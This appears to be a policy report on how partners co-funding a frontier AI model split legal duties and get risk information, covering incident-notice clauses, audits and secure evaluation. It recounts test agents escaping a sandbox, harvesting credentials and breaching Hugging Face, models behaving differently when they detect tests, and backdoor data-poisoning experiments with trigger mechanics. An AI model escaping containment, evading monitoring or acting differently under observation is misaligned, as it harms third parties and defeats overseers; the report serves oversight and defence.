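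However, a model kept in-house can still fall outside the exception. The European Commission also counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A developer that never sold its model could still be a provider if it used the model to run a service for European customers. This gives partners some protection when a developer keeps the kind of internal model that the published Microsoft and OpenAI terms don't clearly cover.

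### Who is the developer in the United States

The three state laws apply to a *frontier developer*. Under the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this is a person who has trained a model, or initiated its training, and has used or intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations. New York used nearly the same words when it amended its RAISE Act in 2026. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the 2025 text, so a contract that copies definitions from the original would be out of date.

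The table draws on SB 53, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; safety framework and audit required from 2028 |
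| Who counts as a developer | Whoever has trained or initiated the training, and has used or intends to use the computing | The same | Whoever trains or initiates the training; intended computing not mentioned |
| Meaning of "person" | Not defined | Includes joint ventures and groups acting in concert; limited to nongovernmental bodies | The same |
| University research | No exemption | Exempt at accredited institutions in the state, as is the state's Empire AI consortium | No exemption |
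| Sharing that does not count as deployment | Mainly for development or evaluation | The same | Mainly for research, development or evaluation |

None of these definitions depends on who owns the computers. In the example, the developer is a frontier developer because it used the computing power, even if it rented the chips. The cloud company probably isn't one, even though it bore 60% of the cost, because it may not have trained anything if it only ran a customer's job.

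The word "initiated" is harder to apply, and none of the laws defines it. Suppose the cloud company orders a model for its own products, approves the plan and tells the developer to start. The developer trains the model, but the cloud company has arguably initiated the training. Both companies could count as developers under the definitions, and each would then have to report a serious incident. The partners should record who has authority to order a training run, because that is better evidence than a log of which engineer started the software.

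In New York and Illinois, the private partners might count as a single developer, either as a joint venture or as a group acting in concert. The laws don't specify which member would then have to publish the reports. The public agency is probably outside the definition in both states because it is a government body, so it could be fully responsible for the model in Europe but have no duties in New York. California's law is less clear about whether the agency is excluded, but it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. If the agency were federal, its contract could override some of the developer's duties under that law.

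### Whether an investor counts as an affiliate

A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, and the main civil penalties in all three states apply only to them. A smaller frontier developer must publish a basic report at launch and report serious incidents, but it does not face these penalties if it fails to do so.

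All three laws define an affiliate as a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controller, but none defines control. The developer in the example has $300 million in revenue, so it is not large by itself. If the cloud company controls it, their revenues count together, for a total of $80.3 billion, and the developer is large. The cloud company's investment alone doesn't make the developer large, because money that buys shares is not normally revenue and a large stake may not carry votes.

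Amazon's capped, non-voting stake in Anthropic, for example, would be hard to describe as control. Anthropic counts as large on its own revenue anyway, so the question of control matters more for a small company or university spin-off with one very rich backer.

A court might borrow the definition of control from US securities rules, which is the power to direct a company's management and policies through votes, a contract or other means. A right to delay one unsafe release probably falls short of that, but broad vetoes over budgets, staff and products might meet it. The developer would bear most of the consequences, since an affiliate's revenue is added to the developer's but the affiliate does not itself become a developer. Fear of becoming an affiliate is therefore a weak reason for an investor to turn down safety rights.

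Investors may still appear in state records. New York and Illinois require a large developer to file a statement with the state. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns 5% or more of the developer. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. If Anthropic goes public as planned, it would no longer have to list Amazon. Illinois also bars a large developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, so a partner that owns shares in the developer cannot be its official auditor.

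### Modifying, sharing and hosting in the three states

The states have no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule. The computing total includes the original training run and any later modifications the developer makes to an earlier model. It is unclear whether a company that makes a small change to someone else's frontier model must count the original run. The California and New York definitions refer to the computing that the person has used or intends to use, which suggests that the company need not count it.

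An earlier draft of Illinois Senate Bill 315 would have treated an unaffiliated company that modified a frontier model as the developer of the new version, if it met the definition for that version, and would have relieved the original developer of responsibility for it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 21, deleted that rule, and the final text does not contain it. Partners in Illinois should therefore agree on who will report on a modified version.

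Under all three laws, sharing a model primarily for development or evaluation does not count as a release, so letting a partner examine the model does not by itself require the developer to publish a launch report. The developer therefore cannot reasonably refuse a partner's safety tests by claiming that they would count as a release. But giving the model to the cloud company to sell to customers would almost certainly count as one.

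Hosts face a smaller risk. In New York and Illinois, only a large developer has to file the ownership statement, but the penalty of $1,000 a day applies to "any person" that develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current statement. Neither law defines "large frontier model". A cloud company that runs the model could arguably be operating it, so it should ask the developer for proof of filing.

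The definitions may change again. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to update them. One factor it must consider is whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered. Such verification would help partners that cannot see the developer's computing records.

### Personal data

Unlike the AI Act, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats organisations as *joint controllers* if they jointly decide why and how to process personal data (Article 26). Joint controllers must agree on who does what, including who answers people's requests, and make the essence of that agreement available to the people whose data they process. Whatever its terms, those people can exercise their rights against any of the joint controllers.

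The EU's Court of Justice held in 2018 that an organisation can be a joint controller without ever seeing the data. The case concerned a company that ran a Facebook page and received only anonymous statistics about its visitors. If the agency and the data partner in the example decide with the developer to train the model on patient records for medical use, all three may be joint controllers. The cloud company is more likely to be a *processor*, which handles data on others' instructions, unless it also uses the records for its own purposes. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, so partners should check the current text before signing.

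### Where duties and access do not match

The table assumes that the agency coordinates the project and launches the model in the EU under its own name, while the developer sells it in the United States. The cloud company keeps the usage logs, as Amazon does for some of Anthropic's models.

Under this arrangement, an incident can go unreported without anyone breaking the state laws. The deadlines for reporting an incident start when the developer discovers it or learns enough to believe that it has happened. If only the cloud company sees the evidence, the developer's deadline does not start, and the cloud company has no duty to report the incident.

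| Partner (invented) | EU AI Act | State laws | Personal data | Gap between duty and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, $200 million | Not the provider; works on the agency's behalf if the contract requires it | Frontier developer; large only if the cloud company controls it | Probably a joint controller | Must report incidents but does not hold the logs |
| Cloud company, $600 million | None, unless it modifies the model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Probably none, but should check that any required ownership statement is on file | Probably a processor | Holds the logs and secures the machines, but owes neither task under the AI Act or the state laws |
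| Public agency, $150 million | Provider of a model with systemic risk: must test, reduce risks, report incidents and ensure security | Probably none in New York or Illinois; unclear in California | Joint controller if it helps decide why and how to use the records | Cannot inspect the weights, summarise the training data or secure the machines without the other partners' help |
| Data partner, $50 million | None, unless it brings the model into the EU against the developer's terms | None | Probably a joint controller for the records it supplied | Must answer patients' requests but cannot find or remove their information in the weights |

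## How partners without access learn of risks

A warning about a shared model usually starts with a few people, such as the developer's testers or whoever reads the usage logs. It can reach the other partners through pre-release documentation, scheduled reports, notices of changes or incidents, a board observer, staff working inside the developer, or a whistleblower. The developer's managers control most of these routes.

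### Seven routes for a warning

*Documentation before release* describes the tests and safeguards of a model that is about to launch. The developer's staff write it and managers approve it, often so close to launch that a partner has little time to object. A model that the developer uses only internally may never have such a document, however dangerous the model is.

*Scheduled reports* arrive every quarter or every year, so a finding can be months old when a partner reads it, and the developer decides which findings to include. According to the law firm O'Melveny, large developers must already send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. SB 53 lets them submit these summaries confidentially, so a partner probably can't get one from the state. But the partner's contract can require the developer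 to send it a copy, which takes the developer almost no extra work.

*Notices of changes* typically cover "material" changes, and the developer decides which changes are material. Changing the software around a model can matter as much as retraining it, which is the change drafters tend to think of. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI measured how readily a model attacked the computers around it during a hacking test. The model could be more than a hundred times less prone to such attacks when it ran with ChatGPT's ordinary software and system prompt. A developer could remove both without changing the weights, and a clause limited to changes in the weights would not require it to notify its partners.

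Incident notices should be the fastest route, but they depend on how the contract defines an incident. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology. A company that had helped fund that technology might have wanted to know. But CryptoSlate, relaying a New York Times report, wrote that executives told staff and did not disclose the breach outside the company, because the intruder had not reached information about customers or partners.

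A *board observer* hears what managers choose to tell the board. Boards also commonly ask observers to leave during discussions of legal advice or disputes with the observers' own companies.

Staff whom a partner embeds with the developer hear only what reaches their team, and the developer usually decides which team they join. The developer's confidentiality terms may also stop them from telling the partner what they learn.

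A *whistleblower* decides alone what to disclose, but legal protection mostly covers people who go to the authorities. The EU's voluntary code for companies that provide general-purpose models has a safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which lists non-retaliation against people who give "competent authorities" information about systemic risks. That wording doesn't cover an employee who tells a partner, such as the cloud company, instead. The partners can extend this protection by having the developer promise not to punish anyone who, in good faith, tells a partner's named safety contact.

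### What a provider must hand over in the EU

Article 53 of the AI Act requires a provider to prepare documents for *downstream providers*, the companies that intend to build the model into an AI system, and to make them available without waiting for a request. According to the European Commission, the documents cover the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its architecture and size, its input and output formats, instructions for integration, and the type, origin and selection of the training data. If a downstream provider needs more information to understand the model, the Code's transparency chapter normally gives a signatory 14 days to answer.

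These documents must explain what the model can and cannot do, but the list includes no results from tests for dangerous abilities.

The provider gives the other set of documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, only when the Office asks. They cover how the provider trained and tested the model, and how much computing and energy this took. National authorities can ask the AI Office to request the documents for them. For a model with systemic risk, the Code adds what a worried co-funder would most like to read: detailed descriptions of the safeguards and of the safety tests, including results.

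Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires a model's provider to share documentation with regulators on request and with downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own AI systems. A co-funder that is neither has no claim to this documentation under Article 53, and paying for a model or supplying its chips or data does not make a company a downstream provider. The co-funder can read what the provider publishes, which may include a shortened safety report with commercially sensitive material removed.

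Suppose the developer in the invented example launches the model everywhere under its own name. The data partner has a right only to the published documents. The cloud company or the agency could claim the downstream set of documents only if it had a real plan to put the model into a system of its own, such as a public chatbot. It would then take on a system provider's duties, and the documents might still omit the test results, so a contract clause is the better way to get those results.

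### Incident deadlines, and a contract that allows 30 days

Regulators have firmer rights than partners once something goes wrong.

| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
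| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

The EU deadlines apply to providers that have signed the Code, and they start when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. A signatory that lacks some of the facts must still report on time and record what is missing. It then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting an incident unclear, so two careful companies could disagree about whether they have to report.

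None of these rules requires a report to a partner. The Code asks signatories to make it easy for users, downstream companies and others to report incidents to the provider or the authorities, but it sets up no channel for the provider to report incidents to them.

A contract can make the delay worse. Suppose the developer has signed the Code, and its agreement with the other three partners gives it 30 days to notify them of an incident. An unsupervised AI agent running on the model destroys a water utility's control systems and causes $1.2 billion in damage. The example has to be this severe to trigger every law. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

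The developer discovers on March 1, 2027, that its model was responsible. If it uses all the time it has, this is the order in which others find out:

- March 3: the EU's AI Office receives the first report, which covers the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response.
- March 4: New York receives its report.
- March 16: California receives its report, unless continuing danger required one within 24 hours.
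- March 31: the AI Office receives its first update. The cloud company, the agency and the data partner receive their first notice the same day.

For 30 days, the cloud company may run the model for other customers and the agency may use it in its own work. Both have probably read about the attack in the news without knowing that their model caused it. The state may not tell them either. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that reporting an incident to California's emergency office is not the same as reporting it to the public.

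If the agency had launched the model in Europe under its own name, the clause would also delay notice to the regulator. The agency would be the provider, and its two days to report would start only when it became aware of the model's role. If the developer waited until March 31 to tell the agency, the AI Office might not hear until April 2.

### When OpenAI dismissed its chief executive

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Axios reported at the time, citing a person familiar with the situation, that Microsoft learned of the decision about a minute before the public did.

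Microsoft had no observer on OpenAI's board, and Reid Hoffman, who sat on both companies' boards, had left OpenAI's in March 2023. Engineers working alongside OpenAI's staff probably could not have warned Microsoft of a plan that only a few directors knew about. Microsoft's best chance of a warning was a right to advance notice of important decisions, which FTC staff found in at least one partnership. Microsoft may have lacked that right in 2023, or the right may not have covered the choice of chief executive. OpenAI may also have owed notice but given it too late to be useful.

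A law firm's review for OpenAI later concluded that concerns about product safety had not led to the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive. But a change of chief executive can affect who approves a release and how cautious that person is, so a partner has good reason to want notice. Microsoft obtained its observer seat on OpenAI's board within two weeks of the dismissal. A university or ministry with less bargaining power should ask for such a seat before it signs the funding agreement.

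### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face detected and stopped an intruder on its servers. It announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The intruder was a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing on difficult hacking problems, and they had broken in to look for the answers.

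The table combines OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI ran a copy of Artifactory, a program for fetching software packages, and the agents turned it into a message board and a way onto the internet.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
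| Late May | Agents use the message board and reach the internet against the rules | One team at OpenAI |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about the agents | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after Artifactory fails | Security leaders, who do not know about the message board |
| July 11 | Agents first run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers | Nobody at OpenAI, as far as its accounts show |
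| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | The public |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | Neither company yet knows of the connection |
| July 19 | An alert reveals suspicious activity inside OpenAI's network | OpenAI's security staff |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the two events and contacts Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its part | The public |

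OpenAI (2026) announced that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is accurate for the alert on July 19, but Hugging Face had discovered the attack on its own systems and published the news three days earlier. OpenAI linked the activity to that attack after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, it learned that two of the credentials had already been replaced.

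OpenAI also told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaws that OpenAI's agents had exploited. It promised to notify the owners of other services where agents had used people's accounts, and it regularly briefed its board's Safety and Security Committee on the new controls. A spokesperson said OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED. California's law did not require a report, because it covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes this kind of safety test.

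No public record has surfaced of OpenAI notifying its investors or the cloud companies that host its systems. This is weak evidence that it didn't, since such notices are normally private. But at least one host, Microsoft, had a direct interest. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conference talk on the incident, which described agents collecting credentials from OpenAI's computing cluster, "including Azure Key Vault", a Microsoft service for storing passwords and encryption keys.

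Most of the seven routes would have failed to warn a partner in this case. The model that did most of the damage was never meant for release, so there was no launch to prompt documentation. A second-quarter report might have included the events of May and June, but only if the people writing it had heard of them. A board observer would have known no more than the security leaders, who didn't know about the message board on July 5. An engineer from a partner could have learned of the problem in late May by sitting with the one team that saw it, but might not have thought it worth reporting, since OpenAI's own staff did not grasp what it meant.

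California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If so, a partner that relied on public statements would have learned of at most about a third of them. OpenAI responded that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", as The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported. If that is true, a partner would need an information clause just as much with any other developer.

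### A better clause

These draft terms would bind all four partners, because the cloud company may hold the logs and see an incident before the developer does.

1. *Trigger.* A partner must notify the others when it knows or reasonably suspects that any version of the model, released or internal, has caused or nearly caused serious harm, has got around a security control, or has passed an agreed danger threshold in a test. The same applies if someone obtains the weights without permission. If an employee responsible for testing, monitoring or security knows of the event, the partner knows of it.
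2. *Deadline.* The notice is due within 24 hours, and never later than the first report to any authority. Updates follow every week until the partners agree that they have dealt with the problem.
3. *Minimum content.* The notice gives the dates, the version of the model, the harm and who may suffer it, the steps taken so far, the authorities informed, and what the sender does not yet know.
4. *Questions.* Each partner may put written questions and receive answers within five working days. It may also speak to the staff who found the problem. If the sender withholds something, an independent expert chosen in advance reads it and decides whether the partner needs it.
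5. *Confidentiality.* Recipients keep the notice secret and use it only for safety. Nothing in the agreement prevents a partner or an employee from reporting to a regulator or the police, or from warning someone in danger.

The sentence about employees may be the most valuable part of the clause. In the Hugging Face case, one OpenAI team knew in late May that agents had broken the rules by reaching the internet. Under the clause, that team's knowledge would have counted as the company's, so notice would have been due about six weeks before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Without the sentence about employees, OpenAI could have argued that the 24 hours for giving notice started only when the right managers understood what had happened.

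A 24-hour deadline is demanding, but a longer one could make the notice useless. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. A partner with a three-day deadline in its contract would have heard after the break-in. A 24-hour deadline also gives a partner that is the EU provider some time to prepare the report it must submit within two days of becoming aware.

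A trigger can also be too broad. Models often cheat on their tasks in harmless ways, such as by finding an answer on a public website, and partners would soon stop reading notices about such cases. OpenAI is writing severity levels for its own staff that cover attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and attacks on another company's security. A contract could use the developer's upper levels as triggers, provided the developer cannot change them without the partners' consent. Partners would then also be notified of any event that wakes the developer's security team at night.

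### Trade secrets, security and competition

Safety notices don't need to contain a developer's most valuable secrets. A partner can learn that a model helped a tester plan an attack on a water system without learning how the developer trained it. Developers object that every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. In December 2025 the developer xAI sued to block a California law that requires companies to disclose information about their training data. It argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). That law requires public disclosure, whereas a notice to three partners can be confidential.

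The objection is harder to answer when the partner is small. If the data partner in the example leaked a method worth hundreds of millions of dollars, it could never pay for the loss. The draft clause includes an independent expert partly for this case. The expert can read the sensitive material and tell the data partner only what it needs to know.

The security objection is strongest in the first days after an incident, when explaining an unrepaired flaw would also show an attacker how to use it. The first notice can therefore include the fact that agents escaped but omit how they did it. The partners should also agree on a separate way to send it, such as a phone call to a named person. During the break-in, the agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, so they might have been able to read a warning sent there.

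These dangers justify delaying the release of technical details, but they are a poor reason to disclose nothing. About five weeks after discovering its agents' role, OpenAI published a nearly 40-page technical report describing many of the attacks step by step. By then it had asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks 18 days before that request.

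The objection that sharing risk information could help a competitor applies mainly to cloud companies. FTC staff warned that these companies could use a partner's technical information in competing products. A safety notice can also reveal commercial plans. If the developer reports a fault that will delay a launch by three months, a rival learns that it has three months to get ahead. Competition law may also restrict what rivals tell each other about their plans.

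The partners can reduce this risk by sending notices only to a few named safety and legal staff who have no role in developing or selling rival models. Those staff could tell the cloud company's managers to stop serving a model without telling them why. The order would still reveal that something is wrong with the model, but the developer has to accept that, because a host that isn't told anything will keep running it.

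## Testing a model without its weights or training data

Every warning route described so far depends on someone else noticing a danger and passing it on. A partner that runs its own tests doesn't have to wait for a warning, but it can usually test only through an interface, which limits what it can prove.

### What each kind of access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) was written when nearly all outside testing of leading models was black-box. Such testing can prove that a failure exists by drawing out a dangerous answer, but no finite number of harmless answers can prove that there are no failures. The results also depend on which prompts the tester thinks of, and a developer that learns the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

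Black-box tests still have advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats them as the minimum for any informative audit, partly because they are easy to repeat and show how the system behaves in practice. If the agency in the invented example gets a working attack plan from the interface, the developer can't refute that result by saying its own tests found nothing.

In the example, the filters falsely reassured the agency. Wider access could have corrected the mistake, and most kinds of wider access don't require a copy of the weights.

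A version without safeguards is the most useful thing to request. The developer can switch off the filters, and it may also have a "helpful-only" version that it never trained to refuse harmful requests. The agency would probably have obtained the attack plan from that version with the same prompts.

*Reasoning records* contain the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer. If the record shows the model working out the attack and then declining to describe it, the agency knows the model has the ability. A record without such steps is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

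*Output probabilities* greatly reduce the number of samples a tester needs. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, but an interface normally returns only the token it picks. If the model begins a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, the agency needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. With the probabilities, the agency could estimate the risk from one query, at least for the opening words it thought to check. The developer has some reason to withhold them, since Charnock and colleagues warn that testers can use them to work out a model's size and architecture.

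*Fine-tuning* means training the model a little further on new examples. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. A fine-tuning test therefore helps estimate what a thief, or a partner with a copy of the weights, could make the model do.

In white-box testing, the tester can use the model's internal computations to calculate which change to a prompt would make a failure more likely, instead of guessing. Some of the prompts found this way look like nonsense, so a person would be unlikely to try them.

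The tester can also look for evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model suspected of tailoring its answers to users' politics. If no classifier can identify a user as conservative or liberal from the model's internal state, the model is unlikely to be doing this. Methods for reading the internal state of large models are still imperfect.

A developer can allow white-box testing without handing over the weights. The tester writes the code, and the developer runs it on its own servers and returns only the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. Being unable to share the weights is therefore not by itself a good reason to refuse these tests. However, some results would allow the tester to reconstruct the weights, so the partners need someone to settle disputes over particular requests.

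### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the agency runs n independent tests and sees no failure. If the model fails with probability p each time, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

For 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.1%. If the public then uses the model 10 million times, the results are compatible with anywhere from zero to about 10,000 failures. To lower the limit to one failure in 10 million uses, the agency would need about 30 million clean tests. A single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

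The formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. The independence assumption is easy to violate. If the agency writes 100 questions and rewords each one 30 times, and the model treats rewordings of the same question alike, the agency has in effect run only 100 tests. The limit is then about 3%, or 300,000 failures.

Running more tests barely improves the chance of finding a hidden trigger, such as a phrase that makes the model misbehave. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, so ordinary test questions will almost certainly omit the trigger. An attacker who knows it can make the model fail every time.

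Conditions also change after a test. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift" and give examples such as a new tool, a looser filter or a rule that sends some users to a different model. Any of these can make earlier tests outdated.

Test results also depend on the task. OpenAI notes that many early evaluations treated models as chatbots, whereas current models use tools and keep track of information over many steps. A 0.1% failure rate per step gives an 18% chance of at least one failure in a task of 200 independent steps.

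Finally, a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, raised this concern about the low rates of deception it measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. In an experiment published in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute placed an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. A model that can do this could pass any number of tests without revealing how it behaves with the public.

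Reasoning records, white-box tests and usage logs can help with these problems, but more tests of the same kind won't fix them. After release, a reviewer can draw a random sample of real conversations and apply the same formula to it, though the sample will not include triggers that nobody has used yet.

### Levels of audit and what they cost

The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. They consider black-box access suitable for a minor update or a low-risk model, and partial access to the internals suitable for a large jump in ability. They reserve white-box access mainly for cases where a release depends on the results.

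Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to rate how much confidence an audit supports. The rating covers the whole audit, including its examination of the company's records and decisions. The costs are rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration and access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; interface to several versions, filters on and off, limited internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
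| AAL-2 | Months; some model internals, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

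Auditors could already deliver AAL-1 when the paper was written. The paper described AAL-2 as expected to become possible by mid-2026, AAL-3 as very difficult at best, and AAL-4 as infeasible.

A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost the hypothetical project 0.1% of its budget. If the partners split the bill in proportion to their contributions, the data partner would pay $50,000. Price is therefore a weak reason for a project of this size to skip the audit, though it could be a serious obstacle for a university consortium.

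The partners without access have good reason to pay for the audit themselves, because an auditor who depends on the developer for future work may soften the findings. They should also ask which models the audit covers, because a favourable audit of the public model reveals little about an internal one with fewer restrictions, like the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

Developers tend to describe a narrower role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association, presents third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and supplement expertise "where appropriate". A partner that wants the right to an audit has to write it into the agreement.

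### How 250 documents can compromise a model

Testing the model is not enough when several partners supply data, because any of them could introduce a hidden trigger, either deliberately or by unknowingly passing on files that someone else has tampered with.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published the largest data-poisoning experiments up to that point. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce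 gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

The researchers then fine-tuned an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Without the trigger, the model kept refusing harmful requests and did about as well as an unpoisoned model on standard benchmarks, so ordinary black-box tests would have missed the problem.

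These results are limited because thirteen billion parameters is small for a leading model today and the planted behaviours were simple. The researchers did not test whether a trigger learned in the main training run survives realistic safety training. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

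Even so, partners shouldn't treat a small data contribution as a small risk. A rule that no partner may supply more than 5% of the training data would not have stopped these attacks. If the data partner in the example supplies a million documents and 250 are poisoned, that is one in 4,000. A reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has a 22% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 12,000 documents, and the reviewer still has to recognise the poisoned one as suspicious.

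Software that scans every file would probably catch pages of gibberish, but well-written text with a harmful purpose is harder to catch. The partners can at least have each supplier record where its files came from and keep a digital fingerprint of every batch, which is a short code calculated from the files that changes if anyone alters them. If a trigger turns up later, the partners can trace it without accusing everyone. They can also let one independent reviewer search all the datasets, since the partners may be unwilling to show their data to each other.

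### Checking without handing over secrets

Developers and evaluators both have information to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) cites the high cost of training and national security as reasons for developers to restrict access to weights. Evaluators want to keep their test questions from developers, because a model trained on them may pass without being any safer.

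The simplest solution is an independent evaluator whom both sides trust. The evaluator signs a confidentiality agreement, runs the tests at the developer's offices or on a monitored computer, and gives the partners the conclusions without revealing the developer's secrets. Other industries do this routinely. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. They also suggest that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor, because AI companies regularly recruit from each other.

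**A secure enclave.** An enclave is a protected part of a computer in which a test can run while the model and the questions stay hidden from each other's owners. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the process, which in outline works like this:

1. The evaluator writes the test using a mock model that accepts the same inputs as the real one but contains no secrets.
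2. One side rents a machine with a suitable chip. The manufacturer has built secret numbers into the chip that the cloud company cannot read.
3. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software in the enclave and signs it. Both sides check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the software they agreed to use.
4. The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted. The chip also encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so the cloud company cannot read it.
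5. The test runs once both sides have approved the code. The agreed results go to whoever is entitled to them, and the enclave shuts down.

The cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to work together to break this protection. In the invented example, the cloud company is also a partner with money at stake, so the agency might prefer to run the enclave on another company's machines.

In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined, Anthropic and UK AISI tried the method using GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of secret material. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation.

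*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran three benchmarks on a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B inside a secure enclave. The enclave gave the partners a signed record linking the result to the exact model and test. A user could later use this record to check that a service was running the version that had passed.

The prototype was expensive because its enclave ran on ordinary processors. Handling 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 inside the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without one, and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The paper's summary says the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as a graphics chip, but that figure leaves out the enclave, which raises the ratio to about 48. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the full version, so partners should check which version an enclave test used.

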